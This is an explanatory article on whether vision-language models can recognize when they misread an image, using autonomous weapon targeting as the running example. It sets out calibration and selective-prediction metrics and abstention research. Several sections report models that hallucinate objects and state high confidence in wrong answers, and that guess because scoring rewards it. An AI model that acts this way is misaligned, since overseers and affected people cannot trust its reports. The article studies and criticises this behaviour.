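# Whether vision-language models can recognize when they do not understand a scene

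## What would it mean for a model to know that it does not understand a scene?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe pictures, read charts and documents, and answer questions about photographs and video, such as "What is this person holding?" Many of the replies are right, but some are hallucinations, which are statements presented as observations that the image does not support.

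In a weapon, a mistake of this kind could kill someone. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines autonomous weapons as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A human may supervise and override the weapon, but it does not need human input to work. This definition is not settled. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the American definition needs an update. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. One proposal is that the model itself could prevent the attack by recognizing when it does not understand a scene and handing that scene to a human, so it would not need to understand every scene.

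US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. None of these statements is about VLMs in particular.

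### How a VLM gets from an image to a sentence

Designs vary, but a typical VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of brown cloth can encode that the cloth is part of a sleeve. A small network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text. The language model then processes them together with the question, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words).

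The language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until it picks a token that ends the reply.

These probabilities always add up to 1, so even when the image is dark or blurred, some token is the most likely and the model writes it. The standard design has no separate output for "the image does not show this". The model produces a reply such as "I can't tell" in the same way as "a rifle" or "a shovel", and only if training has made that reply likely for similar inputs. Training data mostly pair pictures with captions and questions with answers, so the model is likely to follow a question with an answer.

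Some information about the model's confidence is also lost in the written reply. Suppose someone asks whether a figure is carrying a rifle, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on one video frame and 0.99 on another. If it always picks the most likely token, the reader sees "yes" both times. In a longer description, once the model has written "rifle", words associated with rifles become more likely, and it may go on to describe a sling or a barrel that isn't visible in the picture.

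Small objects can lose detail when an image is resized, before the encoder processes it. An encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, in patches of 14 by 14, works with 576 patches. If software shrinks a frame 1,920 pixels wide to fit, a person 40 pixels tall becomes 7 pixels tall, half the height of one patch, and anything in that person's hands is smaller still. Newer models accept larger images or process enlarged sections of them, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

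In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) measured how often models decline to answer without special prompting. They altered images, or the questions about them, so that the evidence no longer settled the answer, then tested three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL. Under an ordinary prompt, the models declined between 1.2% and 4.9% of the unanswerable questions drawn from science and engineering exams. Exam diagrams differ greatly from drone footage, and newer models may do better, but the result fits the mechanism. The researchers conclude that better prompts will not be enough and that models need training in when to abstain.

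### The deferral argument

Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Deferral is abstention that passes the decision to a human. Set out in steps, the proposal runs:

1. The model in a weapon will misread some scenes.
2. It can detect those scenes.
3. When it detects one, the weapon withholds force and asks a human.
4. The human decides better than the model would have.

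Therefore the model's misunderstanding need not cause wrongful attacks.

Few people dispute that a model will misread some scenes. Blanchard and Bruun write that AI systems tend to fail in tasks and environments they were not designed for, that battlefield data are often poor, and that adversaries try to deceive the software. They add that the failures can be highly unpredictable or barely perceptible to the user, sometimes until after serious harm has occurred. This weakens any safeguard that relies on a person noticing the failure, which is part of the appeal of having the model flag it.

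The safeguards described for autonomous weapons work differently from deferral, which depends on a signal from the same component whose failure it is supposed to catch. Designers and commanders can limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation in advance, and operators can intervene with a kill switch. A limit on area applies whether or not the model has understood the scene, while a kill switch requires an attentive human with a working link to the weapon.

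The closest thing to deferral in official policy is in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It called for weapons that complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon unable to do so was to terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Here too, detecting a problem can lead to a human decision, but the problem is a failure to stay within set limits rather than a failure to understand a scene. A clock and a navigation receiver can show that a weapon has run out of time or left its area without relying on the target recognition software, but no comparable instrument detects when that software mistakes one object for another.

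A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on each other. Let $m$ be the share of encounters in which the model, left alone, would misread the scene and attack wrongly. Let $d$ be the share of those that it detects, $w$ the share of detected cases in which the weapon actually holds fire for a human decision, and $h$ the share of these in which the human prevents the wrongful attack. The share of encounters that still end in a wrongful attack is

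$$m(1 - d\,w\,h)$$

In an invented example with 10,000 encounters and $m$ = 2%, there would be 200 wrongful attacks without deferral. With $d$ = 0.8, $w$ = 0.95 and $h$ = 0.9, about 63 remain. If the model detects only 30% of its misreadings, about 149 remain, and 140 would remain even with a weapon that always holds fire and a human who never errs. Nothing later in the chain can prevent the harm from missed deferrals, the cases that the system misreads and nevertheless decides itself.

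Detection is therefore the main question. Whether the system withholds force and whether the human judges correctly need testing too, because a failure at either step can cancel the benefit of a good detector. The formula also leaves out needless deferrals, which are cases the system passes to a human but would have decided correctly. These take up time and attention, and a tired operator may get some of them wrong.

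The system's output may also influence the human who receives a deferred case. Blanchard and Bruun point out that one system can change roles with its settings. The American Patriot missile system, for example, leaves the decision to engage with an operator in manual mode but engages by itself in auto-fire mode. A weapon that defers would make the same switch case by case, becoming a decision support system, which supplies information to a human who decides, for the scenes it passes on. Such systems bring the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated output over their own deliberation. An operator who receives an image with the caption "probable rifle" may simply agree with the caption instead of judging the image afresh, as they might if it came without one.

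### A hidden object, an unclear object and a stretcher pole

"Misunderstanding a scene" covers situations that have little in common from the model's side. Picture one figure, seen from a drone, carrying something long.

The object may be hidden. For example, the figure may be walking behind a wall, with only the bent arms and one end of the object visible above it. The image then lacks the information needed to identify the object, so no viewer could do so by looking harder.

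The object may also be in plain view but unclear. For example, the image may show a dark straight line, a few pixels wide, that is equally good evidence for a rifle and for a long-handled tool.

A model can also misunderstand a scene when the image contains enough information to interpret it. For example, a model might answer "rifle" when the image shows a pole with canvas along it and a second person at the far end, which a careful viewer would recognize as two people carrying a stretcher.

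Madhusudhan and colleagues define a question as answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer. It is unanswerable if no answer can be reliably determined, including when several answers are equally defensible. By these definitions, "What is the figure carrying?" is unanswerable in the scenes where the object is hidden or unclear. In the stretcher scene, the question is answerable, and the model answered it incorrectly.

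In this scheme an abstention is correct only if the question is unanswerable. A model that replied "I don't know" to the stretcher image would be marked wrong, even though a weapon that deferred on the same image might spare two stretcher-bearers and a casualty. A high score on unanswerable questions is therefore evidence that a model recognizes insufficient evidence, which is only part of what the deferral argument requires. Scenes that a model misreads appear in the results as wrong answers to answerable questions. On the answerable science and engineering questions, the three models were right 50% to 68% of the time under the ordinary prompt. Their overall abstention rates were at most 3%, so nearly all the other responses must have been wrong answers. Many of those errors will have been in physics or arithmetic rather than vision, but the models still seldom declined the questions that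 they were about to get wrong.

Misread scenes are likely to be the hardest to catch. When a wall hides the object, the wall is visible in the image, so a model can learn to answer "cannot tell" when someone's hands are behind a wall. When the object is unclear, "rifle" and "tool" should each receive a fair share of the probability, and software can measure the split. When the model mistakes a stretcher for a rifle, the encoder may already have produced vectors much like those that rifles produce. The language model then puts most of its probability on "rifle", just as it does when the object is a rifle. A second pass over the same vectors is likely to give the same result, because the model would be checking for the error with the same computation that produced it.

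This gives the model the least reason to doubt, but there may still be some. The second bearer and the canvas are also in the image, and the answer might change if someone rephrased the question or cropped the frame. Researchers would need to test whether these signs are strong enough to use. Models also don't reliably use easier cues, such as a missing part of the image. When Madhusudhan and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the consequences of wrong answers and had it reason step by step, it declined 78.5% of questions that had been reworded so they couldn't be answered, but only 26.2% of those where the relevant part of the image had been masked or cropped away. It declined 43.3% when images were blurred, darkened or partly covered.

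A report of a rifle is unsupported in all three scenes, so it counts as a hallucination in the broad sense of the word. Madhusudhan and colleagues count answers to unanswerable questions separately, as hallucination under insufficient evidence, and treat wrong answers to answerable questions as ordinary errors. The distinction makes no difference to the person under the drone, but anyone comparing published hallucination rates has to know which kind of error each rate includes.

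### What more data could and could not settle

Machine learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, and no amount of training would remove it. Uncertainty about the stretcher is mainly epistemic, since a model trained on thousands of aerial images of stretchers might identify it correctly. Uncertainty about the hidden object is aleatoric. More training could teach the model how often people behind walls carry rifles, but not whether this person is carrying one.

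"More data" can also mean another view of the scene. A second drone on the far side of the wall would show what is there, which no amount of training could do. So when an object is hidden or unclear, the remedy is to get a better view or hold fire, and a human who receives the same pixels has no better view than the model had. Human judgement adds most in the case of the stretcher, where the evidence is in the image and a person would probably see it. This is a problem for the deferral argument, because the model has the least reason to defer in the scenes where asking a human would help most.

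### Doubt about what is there and doubt about what it means

A model can be right about everything visible and still miss the point of a scene. Suppose that it reports a person with both arms raised and a rifle on the ground two metres away, with high probability on every element, and correctly. Whether the person is surrendering depends on intention, on what happened in the minute before, and perhaps on what a raised arm signals in that place. The person might be waving to a comrade. In the same way, a rifle in someone's hands does not establish whether the carrier is a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. (The law of war has rules of its own for doubt about who may be attacked.)

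A confidence score applies only to the particular question being answered. If the weapon's software checks only whether the figure is armed, a score of 0.99 can be justified and still carry no information about surrender, because the system has not computed whether the figure is surrendering. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as matching sensor data against pre-programmed target profiles and technical indicators. A close match leaves little doubt about what the target looks like, but the system can register doubt about what the scene means only if its designers thought of that question beforehand. A VLM accepts questions in ordinary language, which makes it easier to ask more of them but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

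### The sense of "know"

Here, the claim that a model knows it does not understand a scene concerns its behaviour, the information it contains, or both. This does not require a view on whether machines are conscious. A car's fuel warning light carries information about the tank, and a driver can rely on it without supposing that the car is conscious.

The claim about behaviour is that the model declines, or reports low confidence, more often on scenes it would get wrong than on scenes it would get right. The claim about information is that something in the model's computation, such as the probabilities of its words, differs between the two groups of scenes, whether or not the difference affects the reply. A model that writes "yes" whether the probability of that word is 0.55 or 0.99 may have usable information about its errors that its behaviour doesn't show, and engineers could then try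 to make its replies reflect that information. A model can also sound cautious without giving any information about its errors, for example by adding "I may be mistaken" to every reply, right or wrong.

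## How is a model's judgement of its own reliability scored?

To test whether a model's confidence predicts its errors, researchers compare its confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right. The same scores work whether the confidence is a number the model writes in its reply or one computed from its output probabilities.

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull asks when uncertainty makes an attack unlawful. He imagines a drone that searches for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. It recognizes 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

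Suppose this weapon encounters 900 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses. It marks 891 of the armoured vehicles and 10 of the buses as armoured, so it will make 901 attacks unless something stops it. Ten of the 901 are wrong, an error rate of 1.1%. The weapon misses nine armoured vehicles, but the scores below leave those errors out because they don't lead to attacks. Each bus still has a 10% risk of being attacked. The error rate is much lower only because few of the vehicles the weapon encounters are buses.

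### Calibration is an average

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are correct. If $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means that

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that the model reports. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compute

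$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. A model that always reports 95% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.25. Zero is a perfect score.

Now suppose the weapon reports 98.9% confidence every time it marks a vehicle. All 901 cases fall into one bin, and the weapon is right in 891 of them, or 98.9%. Its ECE is therefore zero, apart from rounding. Although the weapon is perfectly calibrated, its confidence doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers, because it is the same for the ten buses as for everything else.

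*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's expected calibration error (ECE) is always zero if it gives every answer the same confidence and that confidence equals its overall accuracy. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that anyone could produce this result on purpose by replacing every confidence score of a working classifier with its average accuracy. The new scores would be perfectly calibrated but would contain no information about any particular case. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that ECE can also stay close to zero while one or a few wrong answers at very high confidence make the risk, by that paper's measure, grow without limit.

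### Giving the weapon something to sort by

Suppose a second version of the weapon has a better signal, perhaps a row of side windows that shows up faintly in some images. The signal splits the 901 marked vehicles into a doubtful group of 58 (8 of the 10 buses and 50 armoured vehicles) and a clear group of 843 (the other 2 buses and 841 armoured vehicles). These figures are invented for illustration. For each group, the weapon reports the share it gets right, 86.2% for the doubtful group and 99.8% for the clear one. This is the sorting version, and the one that always reports 98.9% is the flat version.

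Both versions are perfectly calibrated, so ECE is zero for both. (It may seem odd that "doubtful" means 86% sure, but most vehicles in that group really are armoured.)

The Brier score compares confidence with the outcome answer by answer, so errors can't disappear into a bin:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

Here $c_j$ is the confidence in answer $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Wrongly marking a bus at 98.9% confidence adds 0.978 to the sum, while a correct mark at the same confidence adds about 0.0001.

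The flat version scores 0.0110 and the sorting version 0.0099. Both look excellent beside the 0.25 that a model would get by reporting 50% every time. They are also surprisingly close together, given that one version has isolated eight of its ten errors and the other none. The Murphy decomposition, which splits the Brier score into three parts, shows why. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence value,

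$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\overline{\text{acc}}$ is overall accuracy. The reliability term measures miscalibration, and it is zero for both versions. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the weapon is right, and it is 0.0110 for both. Only resolution differs. It measures how far the groups differ from each other in accuracy, and it is zero for the flat version and 0.0011 for the sorting version. When a model is nearly always right, its accuracy dominates the Brier score and the part that matters for deferral hardly shows.

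Real confidence signals can also have similar ECEs but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and a signal read from the model's internal computation. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to rank, but agreement between answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The ECE comparison is rough because each signal's pooled ECE covers a different set of questions.

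### Discrimination

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". There is an easier way to understand it than the name suggests. Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence:

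$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})}{\#\,\text{pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give on average.

The weapon has 891 correct marks and 10 wrong ones, which make 8,910 pairs of one correct and one wrong mark. The flat version ties on every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The sorting version ranks 841 × 8 = 6,728 pairs correctly and 100 incorrectly, and ties on 2,082. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (6,728 + 1,041)/8,910 = 0.87.

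| | Flat version | Sorting version |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 98.9% for all 901 | 99.8% for 843, 86.2% for 58 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0110 | 0.0099 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.87 |

A weapon can pass its likely errors to a human only if their confidence scores differ from those of its other answers, a property called discrimination. For this reason, researchers now often report several measures together. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which trains VLMs to report their confidence more accurately, gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

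Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a gap like the one in the table. Ferdous tested two small VLMs on multiple-choice questions about photographs of food. For one of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, a plot of confidence against accuracy on undamaged images looked much the same whether confidence was the figure the model wrote or the average probability of the tokens in its answer. But AUROC was 0.49 for the written figure and 0.92 for the probabilities. The model got 99% of about 100 undamaged images right, so both AUROC values depend on a single error. The result under strong glare is better evidence because the model made about 13 errors there. AUROC was 0.69 for the written figure and 0.91 for the probabilities, although the uncertainty ranges still overlap slightly.

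Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and subtracting a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the correctness of its answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift between a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without learning which of its answers were wrong.

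Corrections after training have a similar limit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks' calibration had worsened even as their classification errors fell. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's output scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities. This often corrects calibration very well. But a correction that keeps confidence scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, as *Beyond ECE* notes, so it could not help the flat version find its buses.

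### Deferring the doubtful cases

Selective prediction means answering only those cases whose confidence score passes a threshold $\theta$. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the idea its modern form, building on work by Chow from 1957 and 1970, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to the kind of network that now processes images. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

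$$\text{coverage}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \qquad \text{selective risk}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_j (1 - z_j)\,\mathbb{1}[c_j \ge \theta]}{\sum_j \mathbb{1}[c_j \ge \theta]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

With the threshold at 90%, the sorting version attacks the 843 vehicles in the clear group and defers the other 58 of the 901 to a human, so its coverage is 93.6%. Two of the 843 are buses, which count as missed deferrals, and selective risk falls from 1.1% to 0.24%. The 50 armoured vehicles among the deferred cases are needless deferrals. Because of them, a human who approved every request without looking would be right 86% of the time.

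A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a perfect ranking, one threshold would defer only the ten buses, giving zero risk at 98.9% coverage. The flat version has only two settings, attack everything or defer everything. Its operators could defer cases at random, but the expected error rate among the rest would stay at 1.1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such curves on standard sets of photographs. One of their networks misclassified about 6.5% of small pictures in ten categories. Its error rate on the pictures it answered fell to 4.9% when it declined 4% of them, and to 0.9% when it declined 21%. Their method for choosing the threshold also comes with a statistical guarantee. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, they compared two confidence scores at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% when they used the network's highest output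 probability, and more than 20% when they used a score based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network. They point out that the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities for this purpose, because a threshold uses only their order.

Any system can reach zero risk by declining every case, so a low-risk system should be judged by its coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, there are distributions of cases on which a system that must never err has to decline everything. They show that much better coverage is possible on more favorable distributions, but warn that aiming for very low risk may in general mean very high rejection rates.

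Selective risk is also a poor measure of how many errors a system makes in total. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes generalized risk, which divides undetected errors by all cases, including the rejected ones. For the sorting version this is 2/901, or 0.22%, almost the same as its selective risk. The two measures differ more when coverage is low. A weapon that attacked only 20 of the 901 vehicles, one of them a bus, would have a selective risk of 5% and a generalized risk of 0.11%. Selective risk is the better guide to whether a particular attack is wrong, but generalized risk is more useful for estimating how many wrongful attacks a campaign would produce.

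Traub and colleagues also criticize summarizing a whole risk-coverage curve by the area under it, because that area gives too much weight to errors at the highest confidence and can get worse when the system has improved. Replacing it with the area under a generalized risk curve changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. AUROC ignores how many errors there are to begin with. If the weapon mistook 50 of the 100 buses instead of 10, and sorted them in the same proportions, its AUROC would still be 0.87, but it would attack ten buses instead of two.

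### Choosing the threshold

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), chooses the threshold by cost. Deciding a case costs, on average, the probability of error times the cost of an error. Deferring costs a fixed amount, which for a weapon would have to cover the operator's time, the chance that a real target escapes and the operator's own mistakes. The system should decide only if deciding is cheaper, that is, if

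$$P(\text{error}) < \frac{\text{cost of deferring}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If attacking a bus is 100 times as bad as a deferral, the limit is 1%. The flat version has an error probability of 1.1% in every case, so it defers all 901. The sorting version attacks the clear group, where the probability is 0.24%, and defers the doubtful group, where it is 13.8%. Its two wrongful attacks and 58 deferrals are together as bad as 2 × 100 + 58 = 258 deferrals. If attacking a bus is 1,000 times as bad as a deferral, the limit drops to 0.1%, and both versions should defer everything. Under Chow's rule, the sorting version's ability to discriminate is useful only if a wrongful attack is between about 7 and 420 times as bad as a deferral.

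Few people would want to defend a figure like that in public. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise point out that for self-driving cars, it is hard to put meaningful costs on errors and on handing control back to the driver. The alternative is to set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Neither requires an explicit cost, but Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy: accept cases whose expected loss is below some threshold, reject those above it and, if necessary, choose at random among those exactly on it.

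Suppose that a commander sets a ceiling of 0.3% on selective risk and asks for as much coverage as possible. Attacking only the clear group gives a selective risk of 0.24%, so the optimal strategy also attacks about four of the 58 doubtful vehicles, picked at random, to reach the ceiling. Chow's rule would permit these extra attacks if a wrongful attack were only about seven times as bad as a deferral, a ratio that the commander never chose and may find appalling.

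### A different mix of cases

If the flat version is then used in a place with 500 armoured vehicles and 500 school buses, it still recognizes 99% of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 10% of the buses for them, so it marks 495 armoured vehicles and 50 buses. Buses make up 9.2% of the 545 marked vehicles, but the weapon still reports 98.9% confidence. Its ECE has risen from zero to 0.08 even though the weapon is unchanged.

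Chow's rule also goes wrong, because it relies on the probabilities being correct. If attacking a bus is 50 times as bad as a deferral, the rule defers only when the chance of error is above 2%. The weapon's estimated chance of error is 1.1%, so it attacks all 545 vehicles, including 50 buses. If each deferral carries a penalty of 1, the total penalty for the attacks is 50 × 50 = 2,500, compared with 545 for deferring on every vehicle.

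Discrimination only partly protects the sorting version. If it sorts each type of vehicle in the same proportions as before, it defers 40 of the 50 buses and about 28 of the armoured vehicles. Ten of the remaining 477 vehicles are buses, so selective risk is 2.1%, almost nine times the earlier figure. Buses now outnumber armoured vehicles in the doubtful group, but the weapon still reports 86% confidence there.

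Its AUROC is still 0.87, because AUROC compares pairs and doesn't depend on how many items of each type there are. It can change if the buses themselves are different, though. Suppose the signal works only when a bus is side-on, and the two buses it missed were facing the drone. On a road where every bus faces the drone, the signal would miss them all, and AUROC would drop to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

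Tests on VLMs show similar effects. Ferdous fitted a temperature correction on undamaged food photographs, which cut their ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. On severely underexposed versions, where the model was usually wrong, the same correction raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Thresholds may not transfer either. Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate its confidence from 1 to 5, treated answers rated at or below a threshold as abstentions, and looked for the best threshold. It was 1 for science and engineering exam questions and 4 for questions about long documents. They found both values by checking against the correct answers, which a weapon in the field would not have.

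## Does a model's stated confidence fall when it misreads an image?

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a VLM is to ask for one. The model writes a score, such as "8 out of 10", after its answer. Researchers call this verbalized confidence, and collecting it doesn't require access to the model's output probabilities. The scores help with deferral only if they are lower when the model has misread the image.

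A model's stated confidence may not fall when it misreads an image. The model produces its confidence score in the same way as the rest of its reply, so whatever led it to misread the image may also lead it to report high confidence.

### How a VLM comes to describe things that aren't there

Suppose that an image shows a man in a trench with something long and dark in his hands, and the model has so far written "A soldier is holding a". In the text that models learn from, "rifle" probably follows these words far more often than "shovel". This expectation is called a language prior, and the model has to combine it with the evidence in the image. In an ideal calculation the two would multiply:

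$$\frac{P(\text{rifle} \mid \text{image, text})}{P(\text{shovel} \mid \text{image, text})} = \frac{P(\text{rifle} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{shovel} \mid \text{text})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{rifle, text})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{shovel, text})}$$

The equation shows how a strong expectation can override weak evidence, although a VLM doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text makes "rifle" 20 times as likely as "shovel", while the blurred image favours a shovel by 4 to 1. "Rifle" is still 5 times as likely, with a probability of 83%. If the image were sharp enough to favour a shovel by 1,000 to 1, "shovel" would be 50 times as likely. The expectation improves accuracy in places where soldiers in trenches usually hold rifles, but causes errors in places where they are digging.

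Objects that usually occur together cause errors. If captions that mention a soldier often mention a rifle too, a model that recognizes a uniform may report a rifle even when the soldier isn't carrying one.

Mistakes also build on each other. A model that has mistakenly written "rifle" tends to add details that match, and a high stated confidence is then consistent with the rest of the description. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) lists this snowballing and misleading correlations in training data among the causes of hallucination that earlier studies had proposed for text models.

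Researchers have tested VLMs for misreading images for years. CHAIR (2018) measures the share of objects named in a caption that are missing from the image. POPE (2023) uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and some of these are about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. HallusionBench (2023) includes questions about altered images, such as edited charts. A model will get these questions wrong if it answers from memory.

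*VL-Calibration* reports a more recent experiment, which shows that a model's confidence may depend little on the image. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM from Alibaba, answered mathematics problems with and without their diagrams. Its average stated confidence was 0.93 with the diagrams and 0.70 without them.

### Why guessing pays

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually guesses instead because of how developers train and test it.

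"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation of false statements with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. The paper compares writing correct statements with the simpler task of telling correct statements from plausible false ones. It proves that the rate of false statements after pretraining is at least about twice the error rate on the simpler task, minus two terms that are often small. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

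The birthday result has little bearing on drone images, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact, while the object in someone's hands is often visible. The same paper's letter-counting example is a closer parallel. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", one language model answered two or three in each of ten trials. Counting letters is hard for language models because they process tokens rather than letters. A VLM has a similar problem if its image patches are too coarse to show the difference between a rifle and a pole.

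Later stages of training should correct many errors of this kind, but the usual scoring discourages "I don't know". Under plain accuracy, a correct answer gets one point and any other response, including "I don't know", gets zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets 0.1 points on average, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

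Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and giving zero for "I don't know". If $c$ is the chance of being right, answering pays only when

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > t$$

At $t$ = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. The guess with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points on average, while an answer with a 95% chance earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. If attacking a school bus is 100 times as bad as a deferral, $t$ is 0.99 and the penalty is 99.

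Few tests give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks for language models and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors. Training can have the same flaw. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so "I don't know" gets no more than a false statement.

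In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined most of the questions. Plain accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, but with one point for each correct answer and one point off for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

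In a test of a simple safeguard, four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every question twice and declined if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. A change in scoring could plausibly lead developers to build more careful models, but the experiment doesn't show this.

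When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the models declined more often as it rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. These were trivia questions without images. The tests were run in February 2026, so later models may do better. The result suggests that an operator can't make a model careful enough just by stating in its instructions how bad a mistake would be.

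### Training separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

Developers can also reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. An earlier method, RLCR, gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. The model reports a single confidence figure for the whole answer, so the figure can't show whether the model doubts its description of the image or the conclusion it drew from that description. Confidence in the reasoning may hide doubt about the image.

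The method in *VL-Calibration* (April 2026) asks for two figures instead. The model first describes the image and then reasons about it, and reports a visual confidence $c_{\text{vis}}$ and a reasoning confidence $c_{\text{reas}}$. Software combines them into an overall confidence using the harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

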